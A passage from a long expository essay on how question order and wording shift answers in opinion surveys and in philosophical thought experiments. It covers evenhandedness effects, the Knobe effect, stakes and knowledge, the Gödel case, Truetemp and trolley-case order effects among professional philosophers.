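Experiments on question order keep a question's wording the same and change what comes before it. In the best-known example, from 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters. The figure was 73% among those who had first been asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. In 2020, Peyton and colleagues found an increase of about 25 points with a similar pair of questions.

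Schuman and his colleague Jacob Ludwig attributed such effects to a norm of evenhandedness, the idea that if one side has a right, its rival should have it too. A person asked about only one side may not think of the norm. When she is then asked about the rival, she thinks of the norm and adjusts her second answer to match her first. This should happen only if she already prefers one side, because otherwise her answers would match anyway.

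*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction as part of a project with 25,640 respondents in 12 countries. It used a pair of questions from 1947 about whether labour unions and businesses should be able to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates. In the original experiment, 23% of Americans approved of union spending when that question came first and 16% when it came second. Approval of business spending was 13% when that question came first and 24% when it came second.

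In seven of the 11 new samples that included these questions, people who had not yet answered about the other side clearly preferred one side. In all of these except Iceland, support for the less popular side rose when its question came second. In Denmark, for example, where people were more favourable to businesses, approval of union spending rose from 33% to 38%. In the four samples with no clear preference (two from Germany and one each from Norway and Sweden), order made no significant difference.

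This is good evidence for the norm because the theory predicted both where the effect would appear and where it would be absent. The test is slightly biased in the norm's favour. If, by chance, unusually few people approve of business spending when that question comes first, businesses will look less popular than unions, and approval will also seem to rise when the question comes second. But with samples of up to about 4,200 people, chance is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern.

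Stark and colleagues had less success explaining another order effect, on questions about abortion. In 1979, when Americans were asked first about a married woman who did not want more children, 60.7% said she should be able to have a legal abortion. The figure was only 48.1% when this question came after one about a case where the baby was likely to have a serious defect. Question order had almost no effect on answers about the defect.

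One proposed explanation is perceptual contrast. A medium weight feels light to someone who has just lifted a heavy one, and not wanting more children may likewise seem a weaker reason for an abortion after a more compelling one. Another is subtraction, meaning that respondents may take the second question to exclude pregnancies with a likely defect, just as a general question about happiness may seem to exclude marriage when it follows a question about marriage. In an earlier study, nobody mentioned birth defects when researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, which counts against subtraction.

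Both explanations hold only if people regard a likely defect as the stronger reason for an abortion. Stark and colleagues found that people did so in 11 of their 14 samples, and the order effect appeared in all of those except Japan. But it also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people who had answered only one of the questions supported abortion equally often whichever question it was. In Norway, support for the married woman's right to an abortion fell from 85.9% to 75.2% when the defect question came first.

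Perceptual contrast might still be the cause, since a yes-or-no question can hide differences in how strong people think a reason is. Two stones may both count as "heavy" even if one weighs twice as much. Having people rate the strength of the reason on a scale could test this. For now, there is much better evidence for the order effect than for its explanation.

Neither order nor wording greatly changed how the countries compared. Stark and colleagues found cross-country correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between the percentages from the two question orders, and Silber and colleagues found one of 0.90 between the versions with and without "freedom". Either version would have identified much the same countries as most tolerant of the speech, provided that every country used the same one.

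### When the framing makes no difference

Changes that look important sometimes have no detectable effect, as in a February 2022 online experiment with 1,444 residents of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Respondents rated three "welcoming ordinances", local rules that limit how far the police can help to enforce federal immigration law. One would forbid officials to ask residents about their immigration status. Some respondents read that the rules were meant to encourage immigrants to cooperate with the police, some read that they were meant to show a commitment to inclusivity, and the rest read no justification.

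The police version raised average support by 0.05 standard deviations compared with no justification, and the inclusivity version lowered it by 0.02. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals were about −0.08 to 0.17 and −0.15 to 0.11, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but not one as large as the online welfare gap of 0.44. There was also no clear effect among Democrats, Republicans or people worried about crime.

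This result fits poorly with the theory that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Few respondents had probably thought much about these ordinances, and the text included a reason to support them. Respondents do not seem to have answered carelessly, since Republicans' support was almost a standard deviation below Democrats'. Perhaps their existing feelings about immigration and the police determined their answers. Another difference from the welfare experiment is that everyone judged the same three rules, whatever the justification.

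Wording changes that have no effect may be more common than the literature suggests, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. Schuman and Presser did report one case, in which replacing "abortion" with "end pregnancy" did not change people's answers.

### Do education and firm opinions protect people?

Survey researchers have long suspected that wording mainly sways people who lack education or settled views, but the results for education are inconsistent. In the 1984 GSS, Rasinski found more support for "halting" or "reducing" crime than for "law enforcement". The gap was about 22 points among people who had attended college, about 21 among those who had not finished high school, and only 3 among those who had finished high school but gone no further. In 1986 the welfare gap was 34 points for the college group and 47 for high school graduates.

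Stark and colleagues ran 100 separate tests of whether question-order effects depended on education. Five were statistically significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance alone. When they pooled all the samples, the effect for the abortion questions was somewhat weaker among more educated people, but the effect for the questions about unions and businesses was not.

Education did make a difference in the "freedom" experiment. Silber and colleagues found that, in the countries where the word had an effect, that effect was about 3 points smaller among highly educated respondents. They suggest that these respondents had already recognised the question as one about free speech and did not need the reminder. If so, education reduces the effect of new wording when the wording only points out something an educated person would have thought of anyway. It would not reduce the effect of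 the word "welfare" on someone who knows what it means and dislikes it.

There is less evidence on firm opinions, partly because researchers often have to infer firmness indirectly. Rasinski used political ideology, assuming that conservatives and liberals have more stable views than moderates. Yet conservatives reacted more strongly than moderates to the wording about black Americans. Among conservatives, 35.5% said that the country spent too much on "assistance to blacks", but only 21.5% said so of "improving the condition of blacks". On the environment, the wording gap in the 1985 survey was about 10 points among moderates and almost zero among conservatives. A person can hold a firm view about government assistance and still answer differently when a question doesn't mention assistance.

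### From national samples to individual respondents

The GSS samples adults at random and randomly assigns the wording each one gets, so it can measure how much the wording changes the national result. Samples of online volunteers can show that wording has an effect, but they are less reliable for estimating its size in the whole population. Coppock and McClellan recommend such samples for testing theories and advise against using them to describe public opinion.

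Neither kind of sample shows how a particular respondent would have answered the other version. By the same reasoning as for the disease problem, somewhere between about 45% and 85% of people in the 1985 survey would have answered differently about whether spending was too low with the other wording.

Even a complete record of who switched would not show why. One person might favour food aid and oppose cash benefits, while another might want the same programmes under either name but react badly to the word "welfare". Both would add equally to the gap, though only the second would be inconsistent. An interviewer would have to ask which programmes each had in mind to tell them apart.

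## Philosophical thought experiments with altered details and questions

A pollster who asks about welfare cannot control what each respondent has in mind, but philosophers invent the situations they ask about. They can state the facts that matter, then change one and keep the rest the same. Even then, philosophers often disagree about whether people were right to change their answers in response.

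### The chairman and the environment

The most famous example comes from Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story, chosen at random. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment as predicted. The second version replaces "harm" with "help".

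Of the people who read the first version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the second, 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

Philosophers already disagreed about whether side effects, which a person foresees but does not aim at, can be intentional. Alfred Mele had argued that they never are, while Michael Bratman thought that they sometimes are. In earlier work with the psychologist Bertram Malle, Knobe had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if someone was trying to produce it. The chairman was not trying to harm or help the environment. Mele withdrew his claim in response to an early version of Knobe's paper.

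To check that the result was not limited to companies and pollution, Knobe asked another 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out, 30% said he had done so intentionally. *Norms and the Knobe effect* (2011) reports that follow-up studies found the asymmetry in other languages and cultures, and in children as young as four.

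Knobe's participants also rated how much blame or praise the chairman or lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave higher ratings were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggests that people are more willing to call bad side effects intentional than good ones because they are more willing to blame than to praise.

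*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not. Knobe has discovered something about the concept if it has a moral element, but otherwise something else must be affecting how people use the word. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman favour the second view. As Knobe notes in a reply, they accept his claim about ordinary language but question what it reveals about the concept. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally may sound like excusing him, so people may say "intentionally" just to make clear that he is to blame. This explanation would be more convincing if people had no other way to blame him, but the questionnaire also asked how much blame he deserved.

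Knobe later told Yale Scientific that people compare the chairman's attitude with what they would expect of him. He is equally indifferent in both stories, but by that comparison he seems shockingly willing to harm the environment in one and shockingly unwilling to help it in the other. If this explanation is right, people could be applying the same rule to both stories.

The two versions also differ in less obvious ways. The vice-president says "but" in the harm version and "and" in the help version, so only the chairman in the harm version ignores what sounds like a warning. One group also rated blame while the other rated praise, which might have influenced their answers about intention. The 59-point gap may therefore not be due entirely to whether the outcome was good or bad.

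### Testing whether a detail is relevant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument against relying on judgements about cases. One premise is that irrelevant factors affect these judgements. We can check this premise for a particular experiment by asking whether the competing theories imply that the altered detail is relevant.

Theories of right action agree that a narrator's accent is irrelevant, and nearly all agree that the number of workers on a trolley track matters. In the chairman case, theories of intentional action disagree about whether the altered detail matters. People who call the harm intentional are making a mistake if Mele's original view is right, but they may be using the concept of intentional action correctly if it has a moral element. The percentages alone don't show which view is right, but further experiments might help. For example, if people who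 saw both stories side by side decided that the chairman acted intentionally in neither, that would be some evidence of bias.

People's answers sometimes conflict whichever theory is right. The encyclopedia describes experiments about a deterministic universe, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. People tend to say that a man in this universe who commits a terrible crime is morally responsible, but when asked whether anyone in such a universe could be morally responsible, they tend to say no. If nobody can be responsible, the criminal can't be either. If both answers have majority support, some people must be willing to give both, and at least one of their answers is wrong.

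The inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, notes that some researchers think people believe in responsibility because they are confused, while others think confusion leads people to deny it. If psychologists could show that an error produces one of the two answers, philosophers might have a reason to discount that answer. Knobe leaves open whether arguments of this kind work.

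### Knowledge and the cost of error

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing something depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. In a well-known pair of stories, Bob and his wife plan to deposit money on a Friday afternoon, but the queues at the bank are long. Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife warns that the bank may be closed, and he replies that he knows it will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the low-stakes version, nothing important depends on when they deposit the money. In the high-stakes version, the bank will refuse a large and important cheque they have written unless the money is in their account before Monday.

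Keith DeRose used a similar pair of cases in 1992 to defend contextualism, as *Are folks purists or pragmatic encroachers* recounts. Contextualists think the word "know" has a stricter meaning in some conversations than in others, so Bob's claim can be true when little is at stake and false when a lot is. Interest-relative invariantists think the word's meaning stays the same, but the stakes help determine whether Bob knows. Classical invariantists think the stakes matter only indirectly, for example if worrying about the cheque makes Bob less sure. Many contextualists and interest-relative invariantists predicted that ordinary speakers would say that Bob knows in the low-stakes story but not in the high-stakes one.

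In some versions of the stories, the speaker says "I know" when the stakes are low and "I don't know" when they are high. People who agree with him both times may just be taking his word for it. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues therefore had Bob say that he knows in both versions. They tested 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. They dropped the 22% who answered wrongly when asked how important the deposit was, then asked the rest two questions about Bob.

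| Question | Credited Bob with knowledge, low stakes | Credited Bob with knowledge, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Is Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" true? | 85% | 82% |
| Does Bob know, or does he only think he knows? | 63% | 58% |

With about 3,500 people, even these small gaps are statistically significant, but they are far from the reversal the theories predicted. The results were similar across countries. The gap was significant only in Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan on the first question, and only in Germany and the United States on the second. Dropping people after assigning them to a version can make the groups less comparable, but only a very large imbalance could hide a reversal.

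A contextualist could reply that her theory is about knowledge, not what the public says. Rose and colleagues accept that their results would then have little bearing on it. But they point out that DeRose himself thought ordinary talk about knowledge provided the best grounds for contextualism.

Another possible reply is that Bob had too much evidence. Suppose that someone must check a fact twice to know it when little is at stake, and five times when a lot is. Then only someone who has checked two, three or four times loses knowledge when the stakes rise, while someone who has checked six times knows the fact either way. If most readers thought Bob's evidence was ample, the experiment could have missed a real effect. This reply works better for the first question than for the second, where many people denied that Bob knew and the gap was still only 5 points.

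Ángel Pinillos avoided the problem by asking how much evidence a person needs to know something. His participants read about Peter, a student checking an essay for typos, and said how many times Peter had to proofread it before he knew there were none. The median answer was two when typos hardly mattered and five when they mattered a great deal.

Rose and colleagues doubt that this result is about knowledge. In *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes*, Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer argue that the stakes do not affect ordinary judgements about knowledge. They found that the effect in Peter's case remained when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", and attributed it to the words "has to". Readers may have been saying how careful Peter ought to be. Everyone agrees that this depends on the stakes, so the shift would be sensible but would not support contextualism.

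The two kinds of question also give different results within a single research project. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports a study of 17 populations in 11 countries. Stakes had no detectable effect when the story fixed the person's evidence, but they had an effect when participants said how much evidence the person needed. The study's explanation is that people's beliefs about when to credit someone with knowledge differ from how they credit it in practice. If so, both kinds of answer are evidence of how people think, but they cannot both be a straightforward guide to what knowledge requires.

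Stakes also have an effect in the bank case when people are asked whether a speaker would take back an earlier claim to know. *The stakes effect* replicates this result, which Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou first reported in 2021, and extends it to stories about a third person. Contextualists can take this as support for their view. But a cautious speaker might also withdraw a true claim because she does not want others to rely on it when a mistake would have serious consequences.

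### "Knows" and "really knows"

In the study by Rose and colleagues, the choice of question mattered far more than the stakes. The second question lowered the share of people who credited Bob with knowledge by 22 percentage points in the low-stakes story and 24 in the high-stakes one. Rose and colleagues included this question because readers sometimes adopt a character's point of view. For example, people may accept that everyone "knew" stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors proved that bacteria did, even though nobody can literally know something false.

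Cullen (2009) had already shown in *Survey-Driven Romanticism* that similar changes make a large difference. In one of his stories, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. Bob does not know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. His belief is reasonable, but it is true only by luck, and philosophers usually deny that such beliefs are knowledge.

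An earlier team had asked whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car. When Cullen repeated this question, 29% chose "really knows". When he asked whether Bob "knows" or "does not know", 42% chose "knows". In another story, about a man whose rewired brain makes him always right about the temperature, the same change in wording raised the share who said he knows from 28% to 57%.

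Most of the participants were high-school age and had picked the surveys themselves on a quiz website, so they may not represent adults in general. The groups that answered different versions may not have been perfectly comparable either. However, Cullen repeated his experiments and got results within about five percentage points of the originals.

Cullen argues that these participants, like respondents in an opinion poll, were following the norms of conversation and looking for clues to what the researcher wanted to know. "Really" suggests a high standard, and "only" makes mere belief sound inferior. Even the numbers on a scale can be clues. Cullen cites an experiment by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz in which people rated how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% put themselves below the midpoint, but only 13% did so on a scale from −5 to +5. The negative numbers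 apparently led people to read the bottom of the scale as failure instead of a lack of success. Such clues should matter most when the task is puzzling, as the question about Jill's car is to most people, who can't tell why they are being asked it.

The response format also affected Cullen's results. He asked whether people two thousand years ago, who had excellent reasons to believe that the Earth was flat, knew that it was flat. When respondents had to choose between yes and no, 14% said yes. On a seven-point scale, 44% leaned towards yes, counting half of those who chose the midpoint. Respondents may have taken the scale as a hint that the question was harder than it looked.

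Cullen's figures for Jill's car exaggerate the effect of the format. He compares the 71% who chose "only believes" out of two options with the 32% who chose the most extreme point on a five-point scale. Another 10% chose the next point, and 36% chose the midpoint. Counting these answers as he did the flat Earth answers gives 60%, so the difference is 11 points instead of 39.

If "really" is an irrelevant detail, the shift may be a bias, because the truth about knowledge cannot depend on whether a questionnaire contains the word. If "really knows" instead sets a higher standard than "knows", people are answering two different questions and may be right both times. Philosophers would then have to say which question their theory is meant to answer. A contextualist could also argue that the shift supports her view, because the standard for knowledge seems to change with the conversation. A classical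 invariantist would reply that "really" adds emphasis or caution without changing what "know" means.

People who give the same answer as philosophers may not be making the same judgement. Cullen asked 52 students in Melbourne to explain their choices. Many who answered "only believes" said they chose it because nobody can ever really know anything. These students reached the standard verdict without noticing the luck that makes the cases interesting to philosophers.

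### The Gödel case and its variants

Experiments on proper names show how much results can vary between stories that are meant to test the same theory. Most of them build on a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kurt Gödel is famous for proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. A woman has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. When she uses the name "Gödel", which man is she talking about?

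According to the classical description theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it, so she is talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought this was obviously wrong. In his view, a name refers to someone through a chain of uses that goes back to when the name was introduced, so she is talking about Gödel. He made a similar point about the prophet Jonah. If nearly everything in the biblical story is false, the description theory implies that Jonah never existed, but Kripke thought the story could be a legend about a real man.

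In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues gave stories like these to students in New Jersey and Hong Kong. In the Gödel cases, 58% of the New Jersey students' answers agreed with Kripke, while the Hong Kong students tended to favour the description theory.

A later meta-analysis pooled 13 studies, which used 61 versions of such stories with 4,691 people. On average, 58% of Western participants' answers and 50% of East Asian participants' answers agreed with Kripke, but the results varied widely. The prediction intervals, which should contain the result of a new version 95% of the time, ran from 35% to 77% for Western participants and from 19% to 80% for East Asian participants. A researcher who writes one new story could therefore easily find a clear majority for either theory.

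The cultural difference also depended on the story. In close repeats of the original Gödel case, 55% of Western answers and 36% of East Asian answers agreed with Kripke. The other stories, most of which resembled the Jonah case, showed no clear difference between the two groups. A researcher's conclusion about whether the two cultures understand names differently could therefore depend on which case they used.

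Both theories are meant to apply to names in general, so neither explains why people would favour one theory in a story about a stolen proof and the other in a story about a legend. The variation must come from something else in the stories. For instance, the Gödel story includes another man the name could refer to, while the Jonah story doesn't, and people may be reluctant to say that a famous name refers to nobody. The meta-analysis linked much of the variation to differences in study design, but no single difference mattered in every analysis, and there were too few results to separate the many possible causes.

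The wording of a story can also favour one answer without its author noticing. In *The Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt and Porot (2018) discuss an earlier version about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, an astronomer known for determining the dates of the solstices. Readers had to suppose that Tsu Ch'ung Chih had stolen this discovery. That supposition would make no sense if the name just meant "whoever made the discovery", so readers who follow the story are already using the name as Kripke says they do. To avoid this, Devitt and Porot introduced "a man called Tsu Ch'ung Chih" and afterwards wrote only "that man" or "he".

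### Using a name and answering questions about it

In earlier experiments, researchers usually asked participants whom a character was "talking about" when he used a name. In one of these experiments, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood then asked participants how they had understood the question. Of 73 people, 44 took it to mean whom the character *thought* he was talking about, which is not what the theories differ on.

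Devitt and Porot argue that researchers should watch how people use names instead of asking for their views on reference. They told participants about the theft, then asked for their opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Someone who calls him a thief is evidently using the name for the man who stole the discovery, even if she has never thought about reference. Other participants judged whether a statement using the name was true, or said directly whom the name referred to. A second story concerned Ambiorix, a leader of ancient Gaul whose famous battles turn out to be legends. The table shows the percentage of answers that conflicted with the description theory.

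| Task | Theft story | Legend story |
|---|---|---|
| Give an opinion using the name | 95% | 100% |
| Judge a statement that should seem true if the description theory is right | 95% | 67% |
| Judge a statement that should seem false if the description theory is right | 81% | 96% |
| Say whom the name refers to | 80% | 92% |

The results count strongly against the classical description theory, but they provide little evidence on whether observing how people use a name gives different results from asking them about it. Each figure comes from between 14 and 31 people. In the theft story, 95% is 19 people out of 20 and 80% is 16 out of 20, a difference of three people. Devitt and Porot had expected people's direct answers to conflict with their use of the name, and were surprised that the two mostly agreed.

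Devitt and Porot were also surprised by how much the direct answers had changed since their pilot study, in which only 53% conflicted with the description theory. The pilot had asked participants to complete the phrase "The name 'Tsu Ch'ung Chih' refers to", while the main study asked a full question that began by telling them to accept the story. The pilot also said that students hear "about a man" who made the discovery, while the main study said they hear "that a man" made it. The new wording should have been fairer to the description theory, since the old wording was close to contradicting itself about whether the man had made the discovery. Instead, more answers conflicted with the theory, and when they repeated the main version with 30 more people, 90% did. If the small changes in wording caused the difference, nobody has a good explanation of why.

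Devitt and Porot's explanation of the 67% in the table is less convincing. Those participants judged whether Ambiorix was "a legendary person who did not really exist". The pilot used "fictional" instead of "legendary", and 86% of its answers conflicted with the description theory. "Legendary" can also mean "very famous", so it may well have confused people. But the percentages represent only 14 of 21 people and 25 of 29, and chance could produce a gap of that size.

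A defender of the description theory could object that the story gives the name a new meaning. Readers have just learned that the man was a thief, so they might associate "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" with that description instead of the old one. Devitt and Porot therefore asked a new group what they would say about him to someone from Hong Kong, who would know only the official version. Of the 19 usable replies, 89% still treated him as the thief.

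When people reply in their own words, the researcher has less opportunity to influence them but has to interpret what they say. Devitt and Porot discarded 8 of 22 opinions about Ambiorix and 8 of 27 replies to the imagined person from Hong Kong because they did not clearly fit either theory. Independent coders often disagreed with them about which replies to discard. Devitt and Porot predict that free replies will be less sensitive to wording than multiple-choice answers, and recommend testing this with other stories.

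## The order of cases, and whether expertise protects against it

An earlier survey question can change people's answers to a later one, and an earlier thought experiment might similarly change their judgement about a later one. If so, the examples a philosopher gives before the decisive one could affect whether her argument persuades people. Researchers have looked for such effects mainly in a case about knowledge and in cases about killing one person to save five. They have also tested whether professional philosophers are less susceptible to these effects than other people.

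### The Truetemp case

In 1990, Keith Lehrer published the case of a man who is always right about the temperature, as an objection to reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief that comes from a sufficiently reliable process. In the version most experiments use, the man is called Charles, and he doesn't know that a falling rock has rewired his brain. A few weeks after the accident, he estimates that his room is at 71 degrees, and it is. Reliabilists seem committed to saying that he knows the temperature, but Lehrer argued that he doesn't.

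Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) predicted that readers would compare Charles with whoever they had just read about. Some first read about Karen, a chemistry professor who clearly knows that mixing two disinfectants makes a poisonous gas, because she read it in a leading journal. Others first read about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads. His feelings are right about half the time, and this one happens to be right, but he clearly doesn't know how the coin will land. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that Charles knows) to 5 (strongly agree), the average rating was 2.4 after Karen's case, 2.8 when Charles's case came first and 3.2 after Dave's.

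Lehrer had introduced his case just after discussing clear examples of knowledge, such as perception and mathematics. Swain and her colleagues suspected that by doing so he had unintentionally made his readers less willing to say that the man had knowledge. They doubted that anyone could use the case against reliabilism, and they extended this doubt to thought experiments in general. In 2010 Jennifer Wright reported a similar pattern with yes-or-no questions. After reading about Dave, 55% of participants said that Charles knew the temperature, compared with 40% after reading about Karen.

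Three attempts to repeat the original result failed in 2021, though their samples may have been too small to detect a slight effect. In 2023 another team published three much larger online experiments. The table compares them with the original.

| What people read before Truetemp | 2008 original (average, 1–5) | Experiment 1: 1,626 people (average, 1–5) | Experiment 2: 740 people (% "yes") | Experiment 3: 555 people (% "yes") |
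|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 2.8 | 3.61 | 39% | 61% |
| **Clear knowledge** | 2.4 | 3.47 | 41% | 65% |
| **Clear non-knowledge** | 3.2 | 3.53 | 57% | 68% |
| **Fake barns** | – | – | 52% | – |

In the first experiment, Karen's case lowered the average by 0.14 points, a *d* of 0.10 that was barely significant on a one-sided test. Dave's case was expected to raise the average, but lowered it too. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so these readers leaned towards saying that Charles knows, which is a bigger problem for Lehrer's argument than the order of the cases.

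The second experiment used yes-or-no questions, as Wright's study had. Karen's case again made almost no difference, but Dave's raised the share who said Charles had knowledge from 39% to 57%. The team also repeated Wright's test of a case in which Suzy sees a real barn, unaware that the area is full of fakes built for a film. After reading about Suzy, 52% said Charles had knowledge, significantly more than at baseline, whereas only 26% had said so in Wright's study.

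In the third experiment, the team used Lehrer's own text almost word for word. In it, a surgeon implants a tiny thermometer that puts thoughts about the temperature into the man's head. The clear case of knowledge was now a woman who sees an apple on her kitchen counter. None of the differences was significant.

The team concluded that philosophers should stop citing the original claims. Presenting a clear case of knowledge first, the order Lehrer was supposed to have exploited, had made no meaningful difference in any of the three experiments. The team tentatively attributed the effect of Dave's case in the second experiment to chance, because it did not appear in the other two experiments or in the three from 2021. If the effect is real, it may occur only with a yes-or-no question and one particular version of the story, conditions that have little to do with how philosophers use the case.

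If there were no effect, an 18-point gap would appear less than once in a thousand experiments of this size, so chance is not a very convincing explanation. The third experiment doesn't really contradict the second, because a true effect of 10 or 15 points would fit both. Calculated from the published percentages, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of Dave's case is roughly 8 to 28 points in the second experiment and −2 to 17 in the third. A clear case of non-knowledge may well make people more willing to answer "yes" about Charles. But the suspicion about Lehrer no longer has any support. Neither does the original result on the five-point scale, unless it depends on something about the American undergraduates who took part. The new experiments used online volunteers and did not copy the old procedure exactly.

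### Switch, push and drop

Order effects have been much easier to reproduce in trolley cases. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a woman can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, she can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, she pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into its path. She uses the victim to stop the boxcar, as in Push, but doesn't touch him.

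In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave Switch and one of the other two cases, in random order, to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

| Case | Average when first | Average when second | Effect size (*d*) |
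|---|---|---|---|
| **Push** | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| **Drop** | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| **Switch** | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

In both orders, people's judgements of the second case moved towards their judgements of the first, but judgements of Switch moved about three times as far as judgements of Push. On average, people who read Switch first thought that diverting the boxcar was slightly good, while those who had just condemned pushing the hiker thought it was slightly bad.

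One explanation is that people want to be consistent but find some judgements easier to give up than others. Someone who has said that it is wrong to push the hiker can see that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and she has no strong feeling against condemning that too. Someone who has approved of flipping the switch feels no similar pressure to approve of pushing, which still seems terrible, so she concludes that the cases must differ. Another possibility is that the first case affects which features of the second people notice. After Push, a reader may notice that the person at the switch is killing someone, whereas a reader who starts with Switch may think of her as redirecting an existing danger.

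Philosophers often care less about how bad each action is than about whether the two differ, since a difference needs explaining. Order affected this judgement too. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. By the same reasoning as for the disease problem, at least a fifth of people would have changed their verdict on whether the cases are equivalent if they had read them in the other order.

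### The expertise defence

Most of the early experiments tested students or members of the public. Philosophers could therefore reply that perhaps we shouldn't check thought experiments by polling people who have never studied philosophy, just as we don't check proofs by polling people who have never studied mathematics. Tobia et al. explain that this reply, known as the expertise defence, requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning that irrelevant factors are less likely to influence them.

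Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, had already found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. The later study gave philosophers every chance to use their expertise. The cases were famous, and a philosopher who read one could probably guess the next. Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. They were told to use the time to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they might respond to other versions or descriptions of the case.

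None of this detectably reduced the order effects. Philosophers shifted about as much as other academics in all three trolley cases. They shifted slightly less in whether they rated the two cases the same, but this difference was not statistically significant.

People in the reflection group took much longer to answer than the fifteen seconds they were made to wait. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case and 66 on the second, about twice as long as the others. The extra thought also made them more likely to distinguish between the two trolley cases, whichever one they had read first. Only 39% of them rated the cases the same, compared with 54% of the others.

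The same participants answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. On whichever problem they saw first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described deaths, and 32% chose it when the text described lives saved. This 47-point gap was slightly larger than the 40-point gap among other academics (83% against 43%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the philosophers knew about framing effects and presumably understood that "200 people will be saved" meant exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that this makes it less likely that the effect comes from readers taking the phrase to mean "at least 200".

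Among the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the principle it is usually used to discuss, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% regarded themselves as experts. The order effects were no smaller in any of these groups, and tended to be larger. Of the professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%.

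That comparison doesn't show that studying ethics makes people less consistent. It includes only 99 specialists, so the 95% confidence interval for their 30-point gap runs from roughly 12 to 48 points, and the difference from other philosophers was not significant. With groups this small, the study could also have missed a modest benefit of expertise, but it does rule out specialists being immune to order effects.

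The philosopher Regina Rini found the 2012 results puzzling for another reason. If someone asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to rescue a drowning child but give nothing to fight global poverty, he wouldn't need to consult his intuitions, because he has been writing about the question for decades. He would remember his answer, and the order of the questions shouldn't change what he remembers. Rini suggested that the philosophers whose answers shifted had never settled on one, or had reacted differently on different occasions. This would do little harm to philosophy if they knew this about themselves and didn't base arguments on those reactions.

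Schwitzgebel and Cushman included the question about stable opinions partly to test this suggestion. Rini replied that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable in a questionnaire. Some probably are, but nearly half of the philosophers who got the question did not claim a stable opinion about the trolley problem. A more serious problem is that "stable" could mean several things. A philosopher might be sure that the two cases differ morally, and count that as a stable opinion, without a fixed view about how bad it is to flip the switch.

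### From verdicts to principles

A philosopher who thinks that pushing is worse than switching can appeal to the Doctrine of the Double Effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. Pushing the hiker uses the hiker's body to stop the boxcar, while the death on the sidetrack does nothing to help the five.

In the 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the principle at the end of the questionnaire. Philosophers who had read Switch before Push endorsed it more often (62%) than those who had read Push first (46%). The order had changed whether they saw a difference between the cases, and some of them apparently then adopted or rejected the principle to fit that judgement.

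The gap grew when the researchers also took into account the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that encouraged people to see a difference, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Even among people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Moral luck has no obvious connection with the doctrine, so these philosophers may have picked up a general habit of drawing distinctions or of refusing to draw them.

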